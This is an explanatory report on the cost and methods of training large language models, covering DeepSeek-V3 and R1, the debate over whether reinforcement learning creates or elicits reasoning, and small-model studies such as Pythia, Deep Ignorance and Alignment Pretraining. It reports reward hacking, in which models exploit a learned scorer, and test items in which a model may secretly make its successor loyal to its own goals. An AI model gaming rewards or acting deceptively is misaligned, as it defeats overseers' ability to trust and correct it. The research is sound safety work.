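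Moonshot AI's next model needed further protection against instability. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and reports that it used its training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. According to one newsletter's summary of *Kimi K3*, the designers capped certain numbers inside the network to stop them from growing out of control. The team also found in experiments that starting from an existing image-processing component caused sharp jumps in the size of the training adjustments, and that training the component from scratch removed these jumps.

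Smaller experiments may not reveal such problems at all. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) warns that very large runs have instabilities that are absent at smaller scale, partly because those runs spend many more steps making large adjustments. The team therefore ran moderate-sized models under deliberately harsh settings. These tests can show that one design tolerates more stress than another, but the team still checked the result in the full production run.

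Developers still commonly lengthen the context late in training. Published notes on *Kimi K3* describe four stages, from 8,000 tokens to a million. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports only two, to 32,000 and then 256,000. Its developers found that training longer in the first stage did little for performance on long texts, so they gave most of the budget to the second. Meta's six steps may therefore have been more than it needed, although Llama 3.1 405B and the AliceAI model are very different in size and design.

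Fine-tuning has changed more. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI trained nine specialist models, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to imitate them, instead of improving one model through successive rounds. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi and unrelated to Kimi K2 despite the name, describes training five specialists by reinforcement learning and merging their parameters. Fine-tuning its largest model took 13.3 days, with 4.7 spent on reinforcement learning and 8.6 on supervised examples. These figures exclude the time between stages, when the team prepared data, ran experiments or waited for chips.

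The K2-Horizon team also started training on examples of multi-step tool use before fine-tuning, while it was still lengthening the context. This gives the base model some of the training that earlier developers left for fine-tuning, which makes it harder to tell what each stage contributed. The team released its training logs and checkpoints from every stage, so other researchers can test the model at each stage and try to find out.

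## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (2024–2026): a short second stage that changed the model

Five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, which cost about an eleventh as much to train and was the better model by DeepSeek's own tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, made by fine-tuning V3's base model for about $294,000. R1 solved 80% of the problems on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 39% for V3. DeepSeek published chip-hours for both stages, so outsiders can compare each stage's cost with its effect on the model.

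### The bill for DeepSeek-V3

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took about 54 days, and the team never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the costs, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

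| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 95.6% |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | |

The standard formula supports the total, which many people found hard to believe. Six times 37 billion active parameters times 14.8 trillion tokens is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations per second during pretraining. Dividing Llama 3.1 405B's compute by its reported chip-hours gives almost exactly the same speed. V3 was cheaper to train because it needed less than a tenth as much computation, mostly due to its small number of active parameters. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to get a similar result, 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that the known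 scaling laws still applied to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek says the $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments on the design, training methods and data. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI and MiniMax, that computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total.

V3's fine-tuning also took fewer chip-hours because it drew on another model. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning written by a model from the R1 series, which it hadn't yet released. The reinforcement learning that DeepSeek later described for that series took about twenty times as many chip-hours as V3's entire fine-tuning, so the 5,000 hours almost certainly exclude the training of the R1-series model.

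In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and had cost much less, but "not anywhere near the ratios people have suggested", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, nine to twelve months earlier, and that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year.

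If Sonnet cost $30 million, a model as good would have cost between $7.5 million and $10.6 million by the time of V3 on Amodei's trend. V3 would then be cheaper than the trend, but by less than a factor of two. Amodei also considered Sonnet still clearly better than V3. He runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, but his explanation fits the arithmetic.

He also cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. If so, V3's final run needed only a small part of DeepSeek's computing capacity, since all the chips together could have supplied the 2.788 million GPU hours in less than two and a half days.

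### Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on V3's base model with no example answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls the result R1-Zero. The team asked the model to write its reasoning before its answer, and gave it mathematics, programming, science and logic questions with answers that a program could check. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

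Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536.
2. A program scored each attempt. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming it ran the code on test cases. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one nothing. Attempts also earned credit for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.
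3. The program compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question, using the formula below.
4. The training program adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. It limited the size of each change, and penalized the model for moving too far from a recent checkpoint.

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

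The table shows the advantage when only correctness counts.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | |

A rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question, so this method can only build on solutions the model already finds occasionally.

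The score also applies to the whole attempt. If a correct attempt contains a mistake and its correction, training makes both more likely. Because nobody marks the individual steps, the method needs little human labour but a lot of computing. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. This took about 198 hours on 512 chips and cost $202,000, roughly four cents an attempt.

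DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning tasks because, in long runs, a model tends to exploit flaws in such a scorer to get high scores for bad answers. This problem is known as reward hacking.

### What changed during those eight days

The team tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 to 23 of the 30 problems. When the team took its most common answer from several attempts at each problem, it solved 26.

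Leaked test questions probably don't explain the improvement. DeepSeek filtered them out of its training data, although it acknowledges that the filter would miss reworded copies. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff for V3's training data, R1-Zero scored 88.1%, while the ordinary version of V3 scored 43.2%.

R1-Zero also developed behaviors that DeepSeek hadn't set out to teach. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The researchers counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", which became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

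This timing may be partly due to the team's settings, because a model that reaches the length limit can't go back and check its answer. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both accuracy and length jumped.

The base model's pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then favor the good ones.

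### Turning R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero was good at contest problems, but it mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, testing a checkpoint after each stage. The table gives scores in percent.

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | General requests (AlpacaEval) |
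|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

A team that tested only at the end would have missed that Dev1 was 19 points worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. Some losses remained in the finished R1, which scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 75.8% for R1-Zero.

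R1's first-person style of reasoning came mostly from the readable examples. DeepSeek chose that style because users liked it, but warns that it may lead them to trust the model too much.

For the last stage, DeepSeek needed a neural network to score answers that no program could check, and the team ran into reward hacking. In one experiment, the model's scores kept rising while it got worse at programming contests. In the final run, DeepSeek used the neural network's scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

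R1 itself took 41,000 chip-hours, and creating its training examples took another 5,000. With R1-Zero's 101,000, the total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3. This excludes pretraining, because DeepSeek already had the base model. It also excludes trial runs on a smaller 30-billion-parameter model, which gave the team the confidence to use the large one.

### Does this training create abilities or elicit them?

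R1-Zero appears to have learned to reason in eight days, but its base model may already have been able to solve most of the same problems, though seldom on the first try. Chain-of-thought prompts had earlier raised GPT-3's scores, which showed that a model's ordinary answers can fall well short of what it can do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this explanation by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, then

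pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 80% and lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 50 | 82% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model seems far more capable. With 50, the base model has overtaken it. (In practice the researchers don't know p. They take n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct one. With 3 correct out of 16, for instance, pass@2 is 35%.)

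Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The table shows one of their runs, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested the model on 821 olympiad-level problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
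| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's first-attempt success rate but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On AIME 2024, a trained model of the same size solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four others.

With enough attempts a model may guess a numerical answer, so the researchers checked the reasoning by hand. They examined six of the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved and found at least one sound solution for five of them. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass every test. The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, using the same calculation as for loss. For the two problems they examined, those answers were among the ones the base model was already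 likely to write.

DeepSeek itself concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power can bring it out.

The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range is weaker. Yue and colleagues compared six versions of the method on the same test, and models trained with three of them scored the same as the base model or just above it when given 256 attempts. Letting the model make 32 attempts per question during training instead of 8 also helped a little, though the base model still scored higher in the end.

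Yue and colleagues' run was also short. It had 450 steps, each with 128 questions and 8 attempts per question, for a total of about 460,000 attempts. That is less than a tenth of the number in R1-Zero's training, and their model was much smaller and gave shorter answers. They leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Other researchers argue that it can. ProRL, a 2025 paper that *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) cites, makes this argument for prolonged reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes it for curriculum training, in which a model generally works up from easier to harder problems.

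A simple example suggests why both might work. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts will contain a success only 0.16% of the time, so a short run will almost never learn from that problem. If practice on easier problems raises the chance to one in 100, that figure rises to 15%, and the model can start learning from the hard problem directly.

Whether that training created an ability or elicited an existing one depends on how many attempts testers consider reasonable. The base model would have had only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts, so by that test the ability is new, but in 10,000 attempts it would probably have solved the problem at least once. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Their evidence favours elicitation fairly strongly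 for runs of a few hundred steps. It is much weaker for runs like R1-Zero's, and hardly applies to the larger runs since.

Training on a stronger model's answers more clearly adds to what a model can do. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested.

A base model that solves 10% of a set of problems may be one cheap training run away from solving 28%. Developers can get an early warning of this by giving the base model 256 attempts at each problem before that run. The warning is rough, because all six versions of the method left the trained model's first-attempt score more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. The test also requires a way to check the answers. Someone without one can't pick the one correct solution out of 256, so for most users the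 gain from reinforcement learning is real whatever its origin.

### The second stage grows

DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to fine-tune V3 and, within a few months, 147,000 on R1. MiniMax then used about 258,000 on the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). It ran 512 H800s, the same number as DeepSeek, but for three weeks instead of eight days, which cost about $530,000. These sums are still small compared with the estimated cost of Grok 4 or GPT-4.5, and the largest American developers don't publish comparable figures.

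DeepSeek's next generation has a more elaborate second stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a larger model with 49 billion active parameters that was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula, its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. At V3's speed and price, that would cost about $16 million.

To fine-tune V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several areas, including mathematics, programming and tool use. It started each specialist from the base model and trained it first on examples, then with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained a single model to combine the specialists, much as Moonshot AI did with the nine behind Kimi K3.

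The combined model learned from answers it wrote itself. At each token, the training program compared the model's probabilities with a specialist's. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gave it 0.05, that token added 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.05), or 1.15, to the penalty. The model got feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning R1-Zero got a single score for an answer that might be thousands of tokens long. But each specialist first needs its own reinforcement learning run, so the number of runs grows with the number of areas.

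The model's design also affects the cost of this stage. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, to produce the next token. Such savings make longer reinforcement learning runs affordable.

Pretraining may be getting cheaper too. In September 2026 the American start-up Magic claimed to have matched V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. Nobody outside the company has reviewed the claim. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports the loss per byte on private program code, recent research papers and solutions to unpublished mathematics problems, all held back from training. Magic credits the saving to dozens of changes in design, training method and data, and says that many ideas that improved tiny models did not help large ones.

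Magic removed from the comparison any documents that overlapped with its training data, and had another company confirm its measurements of the rival models. But it chose the tests, and gave less weight to subjects such as local news because it wants to build a model for programming and AI research. Its estimate of the saving over V4-Pro depends heavily on the text, ranging from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote the mathematical solutions, which could favour any model trained on similar writing. A low loss also doesn't establish how well the model would do after a second stage like R1's.

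If the claim is correct, a developer could pretrain a base model like V4-Pro's for about as much as MiniMax spent on reinforcement learning for M1. The second stage would then make up much of the training cost.

### Can a developer forecast the result?

DeepSeek had promising results from a small model before it trained R1-Zero, but it reports no forecast of the final score. In October 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* noted that the field still had no forecasting method for reinforcement learning comparable to the scaling laws for pretraining, and proposed one. Its experiments used more than 400,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $800,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

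They fitted S-shaped curves to the share of problems a model solves as training continues. A curve of this kind has the form

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M / C)^B)

where R₀ is the score at the start, C the compute spent so far, A the ceiling that the score approaches, M the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. Unlike loss, which can go on falling slowly for as long as anyone has measured, a success rate can't pass 100%, and it may level off well below that.

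The ceiling matters because a recipe that improves quickly may also stop improving early. In the invented example below, both recipes start at 20% and have a steepness of 1. The fast one reaches half its gain after 2,000 chip-hours and has a ceiling of 50%. The slow one takes 10,000 chip-hours to reach half its gain but has a ceiling of 70%.

| Chip-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
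| 1,000 | 30% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 65% |

A team that compared them after 1,000 hours would choose the wrong one. To do better, it has to run both long enough to see the curves bend, then estimate their ceilings.

The researchers tested their method on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to the early part of a run, then continued the run to 100,000 chip-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took. The measured scores followed the forecast closely. Scores on AIME 2024, which wasn't part of the training, also rose steadily.

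This result is useful but more limited than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which used no results from GPT-4's own run. Here the developer has to start the run and pay for the early part before it can forecast the rest. Larger models reached higher ceilings, so a small model's curve doesn't directly give the ceiling for a large one.

The forecast also assumes that the recipe stays the same. In R1-Zero's run, accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and a curve fitted to the first 8,000 steps could not have predicted that jump. It also would not have predicted that the model would start writing "wait" and checking its work. DeepSeek found this behavior by reading the answers.

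## Small open models: repeating pretraining to learn what it does

To test whether R1-Zero's quick progress came from the worked reasoning in V3's pretraining data, DeepSeek would have had to remove that text, pretrain V3 again for another $5.3 million, and repeat the reinforcement learning. Meta couldn't afford a second run to check its changes to Llama 3.1 405B's data. Hardly anyone would consider repeating a $139 million run for such a test.

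Researchers do these experiments on small models instead. By the standard formula, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/4,400 of the hypothetical run. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts each such run at about 20,000 H100-hours, which costs $40,000 at $2 an hour. A research group can pay for several of these runs, change one thing in the training text each time, and compare the results. Researchers can answer some questions without a new run, because a few developers publish the checkpoints they saved during training.

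### Pythia and Olmo 3

Before 2023, outsiders had little material for studying training. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's parameters, and the open models of the time came with at most about 30 checkpoints, often without a record of the order in which the model had processed its data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a set of models to make such study easier. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes the 16 models, which come in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained one model of each size on a public text collection called the Pile, and another on a copy with near-duplicates removed.

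Every Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, and within each set all eight sizes processed the same text in the same order. The team prioritized this consistency between sizes over the best possible performance. It saved 154 checkpoints per model, including extra ones from the first thousand steps, when a model changes fastest, and released a tool that reconstructs the exact batch used at any step. Training the largest model took about 7% as much compute as training GPT-3.

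One of Pythia's first experiments tested whether a model memorizes late text more than early text. The researchers gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The memorized passages were spread evenly over the run, though the researchers had expected more of them to come from late in it. A developer therefore can't protect private text by putting it at the beginning. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting it there anyway, because the developer could then test an early checkpoint to see whether the model had memorized it, before the run is over.

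They also compared accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions with how often the relevant numbers or names had appeared in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy became correlated with frequency after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. The smaller models mostly showed no such correlation, and those below a billion parameters rarely answered correctly.

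The Allen Institute for AI, another nonprofit, has since released similarly open but much stronger models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, and reports how many days the larger one took to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. The institute also published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints from every stage.

| Stage | Days | Work |
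|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 44.5 | 5.5 trillion tokens, on 512 chips at first and then on all 1,024 |
| Higher-quality data | 1.5 | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, then merged |
| Longer texts | 1 | 100 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | 9 | Supervised examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning |

That makes 56 days, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This figure covers the whole cluster from start to finish, including time spent on crashes and tests, so it isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's $5.576 million for V3. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues measured, main pretraining should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours, but the stated number of days works out to about 977,000. Interruptions and other engineering trouble therefore probably took about a fifth of the time, twice the share that Meta lost.

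Fine-tuning took 16% of the days partly because the team ran its stages several times to find good settings. Ettinger and colleagues explain that this took trial and error because the theory is less developed than for pretraining. After the first release, they got a better model by continuing the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would add about $226,000 to the cost.

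Open data also helps researchers study the disputed question of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or elicits them. If a base model has already processed the test questions, even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its scores as much as rewards for correct answers. Researchers can't rule out this earlier exposure when a developer publishes a model's parameters but not its data. The Olmo 3 team removed overlaps with the pretraining data from a set of reinforcement learning problems and released the set for experiments on this question.

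### When a model forms its concepts

A test score at each checkpoint shows when a model can do something, but not what changed inside it. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) looked inside two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 32 of the 154 checkpoints.

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the larger model. Researchers can approximate this list by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a plural noun. Features are hard to follow through training if each checkpoint has its own dictionary. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a later paper that uses a similar method, explains that separately fitted dictionaries contain partly different features, so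 matching them leads to errors. Ge and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all 32 checkpoints. Each feature is the same across checkpoints but can vary in strength, and a strength near zero means the model doesn't have the feature yet.

Some features were present by chance at the random start. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through the run. Features that respond to the preceding token came first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help a model continue a repeated phrase mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For example, they help it predict "Lovelace" after "Ada" when the full name occurred earlier in the text.

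More complex features tended to be strongest later in training, but only weakly. Ge and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, and found a correlation of 0.31 between a feature's rating and the time at which it was strongest. Differences in complexity therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

The loss fell fastest in the first phase of training, before most features had formed. In that phase the model learned the simplest things, which were how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The model started to build features in large numbers only after its loss had approached the lowest value possible with those statistics alone.

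The researchers also checked that the features matter to the model's answers. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" instead of "is", a model has to connect the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's performance on this task.

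*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies a similar method to Pythia checkpoints from 1 billion to 286 billion tokens. Features tied to particular tokens gave way to more abstract grammatical ones, and the model kept changing in this way after its accuracy had stopped improving.

These results come from one family of models, Pythia, and from simple tasks, mostly grammar and copying, because Pythia models can't do much that is harder. The common starting point near step 1,000 may partly result from the Pythia training recipe, since both models processed the same text in batches of the same size.

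### Changing the text and training again

Researchers can use checkpoints to see when a model changed during training, but rarely to identify which text caused the change. For instance, models calculate more accurately with numbers that appear often in the training text, but this may be partly because those numbers are easier to calculate with. To find the cause, researchers have to change the text and train the model again.

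Biderman and colleagues did this cheaply by repeating only the end of a run. For four sizes of model, they went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, 7% of the training, and continued with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. When tested on matching pronouns to people in given occupations, all four models gave fewer stereotyped answers than before, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model came to favour answers that went against the stereotype. At the hypothetical developer's speed and price, repeating 7% of that model's training would cost about $1,200.

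That works for replacing text, but a model that has already learned something from the first 93% of its data will usually retain it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that had never learned about biological threats, so they pretrained them from the beginning. This matters for models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can fine-tune them to stop refusing to answer.

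They filtered the data in up to two steps. A program first flagged every document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which caught 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the dataset. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed everything flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total with filtered data, they repeated some of the remaining text.

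To measure what the filtered models didn't know, the team used an existing multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to the dangerous material but not dangerous itself. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which the model judges each answer separately. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense were about as good as the unfiltered model's.

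The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected only by the best existing fine-tuning methods. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid those other protections, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

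This is useful evidence about elicitation. When a small amount of training brings an ability back, the model probably already had it. The attack used about a two-thousandth as many tokens as pretraining, and its limited success suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. Filtering isn't an absolute barrier, because an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can run more, though O'Brien and colleagues think that an attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing power. The filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web.

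### Text about AI and the behaviour of AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Earlier studies had removed toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to provoke. Tice and colleagues investigated one such tendency. Pretraining data contains many stories and articles in which an AI deceives people or seeks power, and they wanted to know whether learning from these makes a model more likely to choose such actions when told it is an AI assistant.

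The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One started from the unfiltered model from "Deep Ignorance". They removed most text about AI from the training data for another. They trained the other two on all the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

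The test has 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The team wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles about AI safety and produced the invented documents to match them. It wrote the other 1,503 from textbooks and made no documents for those. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option.

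| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is better evidence than the article column. For each article question, the added documents included about 2,800 on a similar situation, so the article results partly measure whether the model learned what it was shown. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so their fall from 40% to 6% is harder to explain that way. The harmful effect of the bad examples didn't carry over to the textbook questions, and the rise from 45% to 51% on the article questions could be partly luck, because the team trained only one model of each kind.

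All four models then got the same fine-tuning, on more than two million conversations and some preference pairs. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad option on 34% of the article questions and the one trained on good examples on 9%, so the difference from pretraining survived this fine-tuning. But the model trained on bad examples did better after fine-tuning than the ordinary model, so a developer that measured only the base models would have ranked these two the wrong way round. Tice and colleagues say that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

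The timing of the documents made only a small difference. In another version, the team trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After fine-tuning, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The extra training would cost about $70 if it ran as efficiently as the main run.

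Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. A more basic weakness of the method is that choosing between two written options is very different from acting. A model this small can't carry out a long task with tools, let alone hide its intentions while doing so, and Tice and colleagues say they measured tendencies, not the ability to act on them. Their fine-tuning also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning that frontier developers now use.

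### Bringing an ability forward

These experiments explain abilities and tendencies that a small model already has. Developers also want to know which abilities the next, larger model will have. This is hard to predict for tasks that small models can't do at all, as with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores. The Olmo 3 team compared data mixtures on models with at most a billion parameters. Many of these models scored no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so the team measured their loss on the correct answers instead.

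In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether it is possible to predict if the next generation of models will do better than chance on a task when today's models, given a few examples in the prompt, do not. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data and fitted a curve that predicts when the ability will appear.

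Suppose that a developer's largest model used 16 units of compute and is still guessing on some task. The developer fine-tunes this model and smaller ones on different numbers of examples, and notes the smallest amount of compute at which a model beats chance. (These numbers are invented.)

| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 16 |
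| 100 | 32 (forecast) |
| 10 | 64 (forecast) |

With a tenth as many examples, the model needs twice as much compute. A prompt fits about ten examples, so the developer would expect the ability to appear without fine-tuning at around 64 units, four times the compute of its largest model.

Snell and colleagues tested the real method on four sets of questions that large open models could already answer, including school mathematics and general knowledge, so that they could check the forecasts. Using only small models, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, that gives about ten months' notice. OpenAI's programming forecast covered a thousandfold increase, but for an easier kind of task.

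Ten months could be enough for a developer to prepare safeguards, if it applies the method to its latest large model. A university with a 7-billion-parameter model couldn't use the method to learn anything about frontier models. Like better scoring, the method helps only with tasks that somebody has already thought of.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

Small models don't have the abilities that frontier developers worry about most, such as breaking into computer systems or deceiving testers over a long task. Experiments on small models therefore seem unable to reveal which text produces those abilities.

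Some effects of data hold over a wide range of model sizes. Changing the pronouns in the training data reduced stereotyped answers in Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the effect tended to be larger in the larger models. Ge and colleagues saw the same two phases of learning in models that differed 43-fold in size. The Olmo 3 team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model with little further change and got a strong result. However, the team did not train another model of that size with a different recipe for comparison.

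Other findings have changed with model size. In Pythia, word frequency was barely linked to accuracy below 2.8 billion parameters, so a team with only the smaller models would have concluded that frequency didn't matter. Practice problems that greatly improved Meta's 8-billion-parameter model barely helped its 405-billion-parameter model. A trend over several sizes is therefore much better evidence than a result at one size, and "Deep Ignorance" and "Alignment Pretraining" each used only one.

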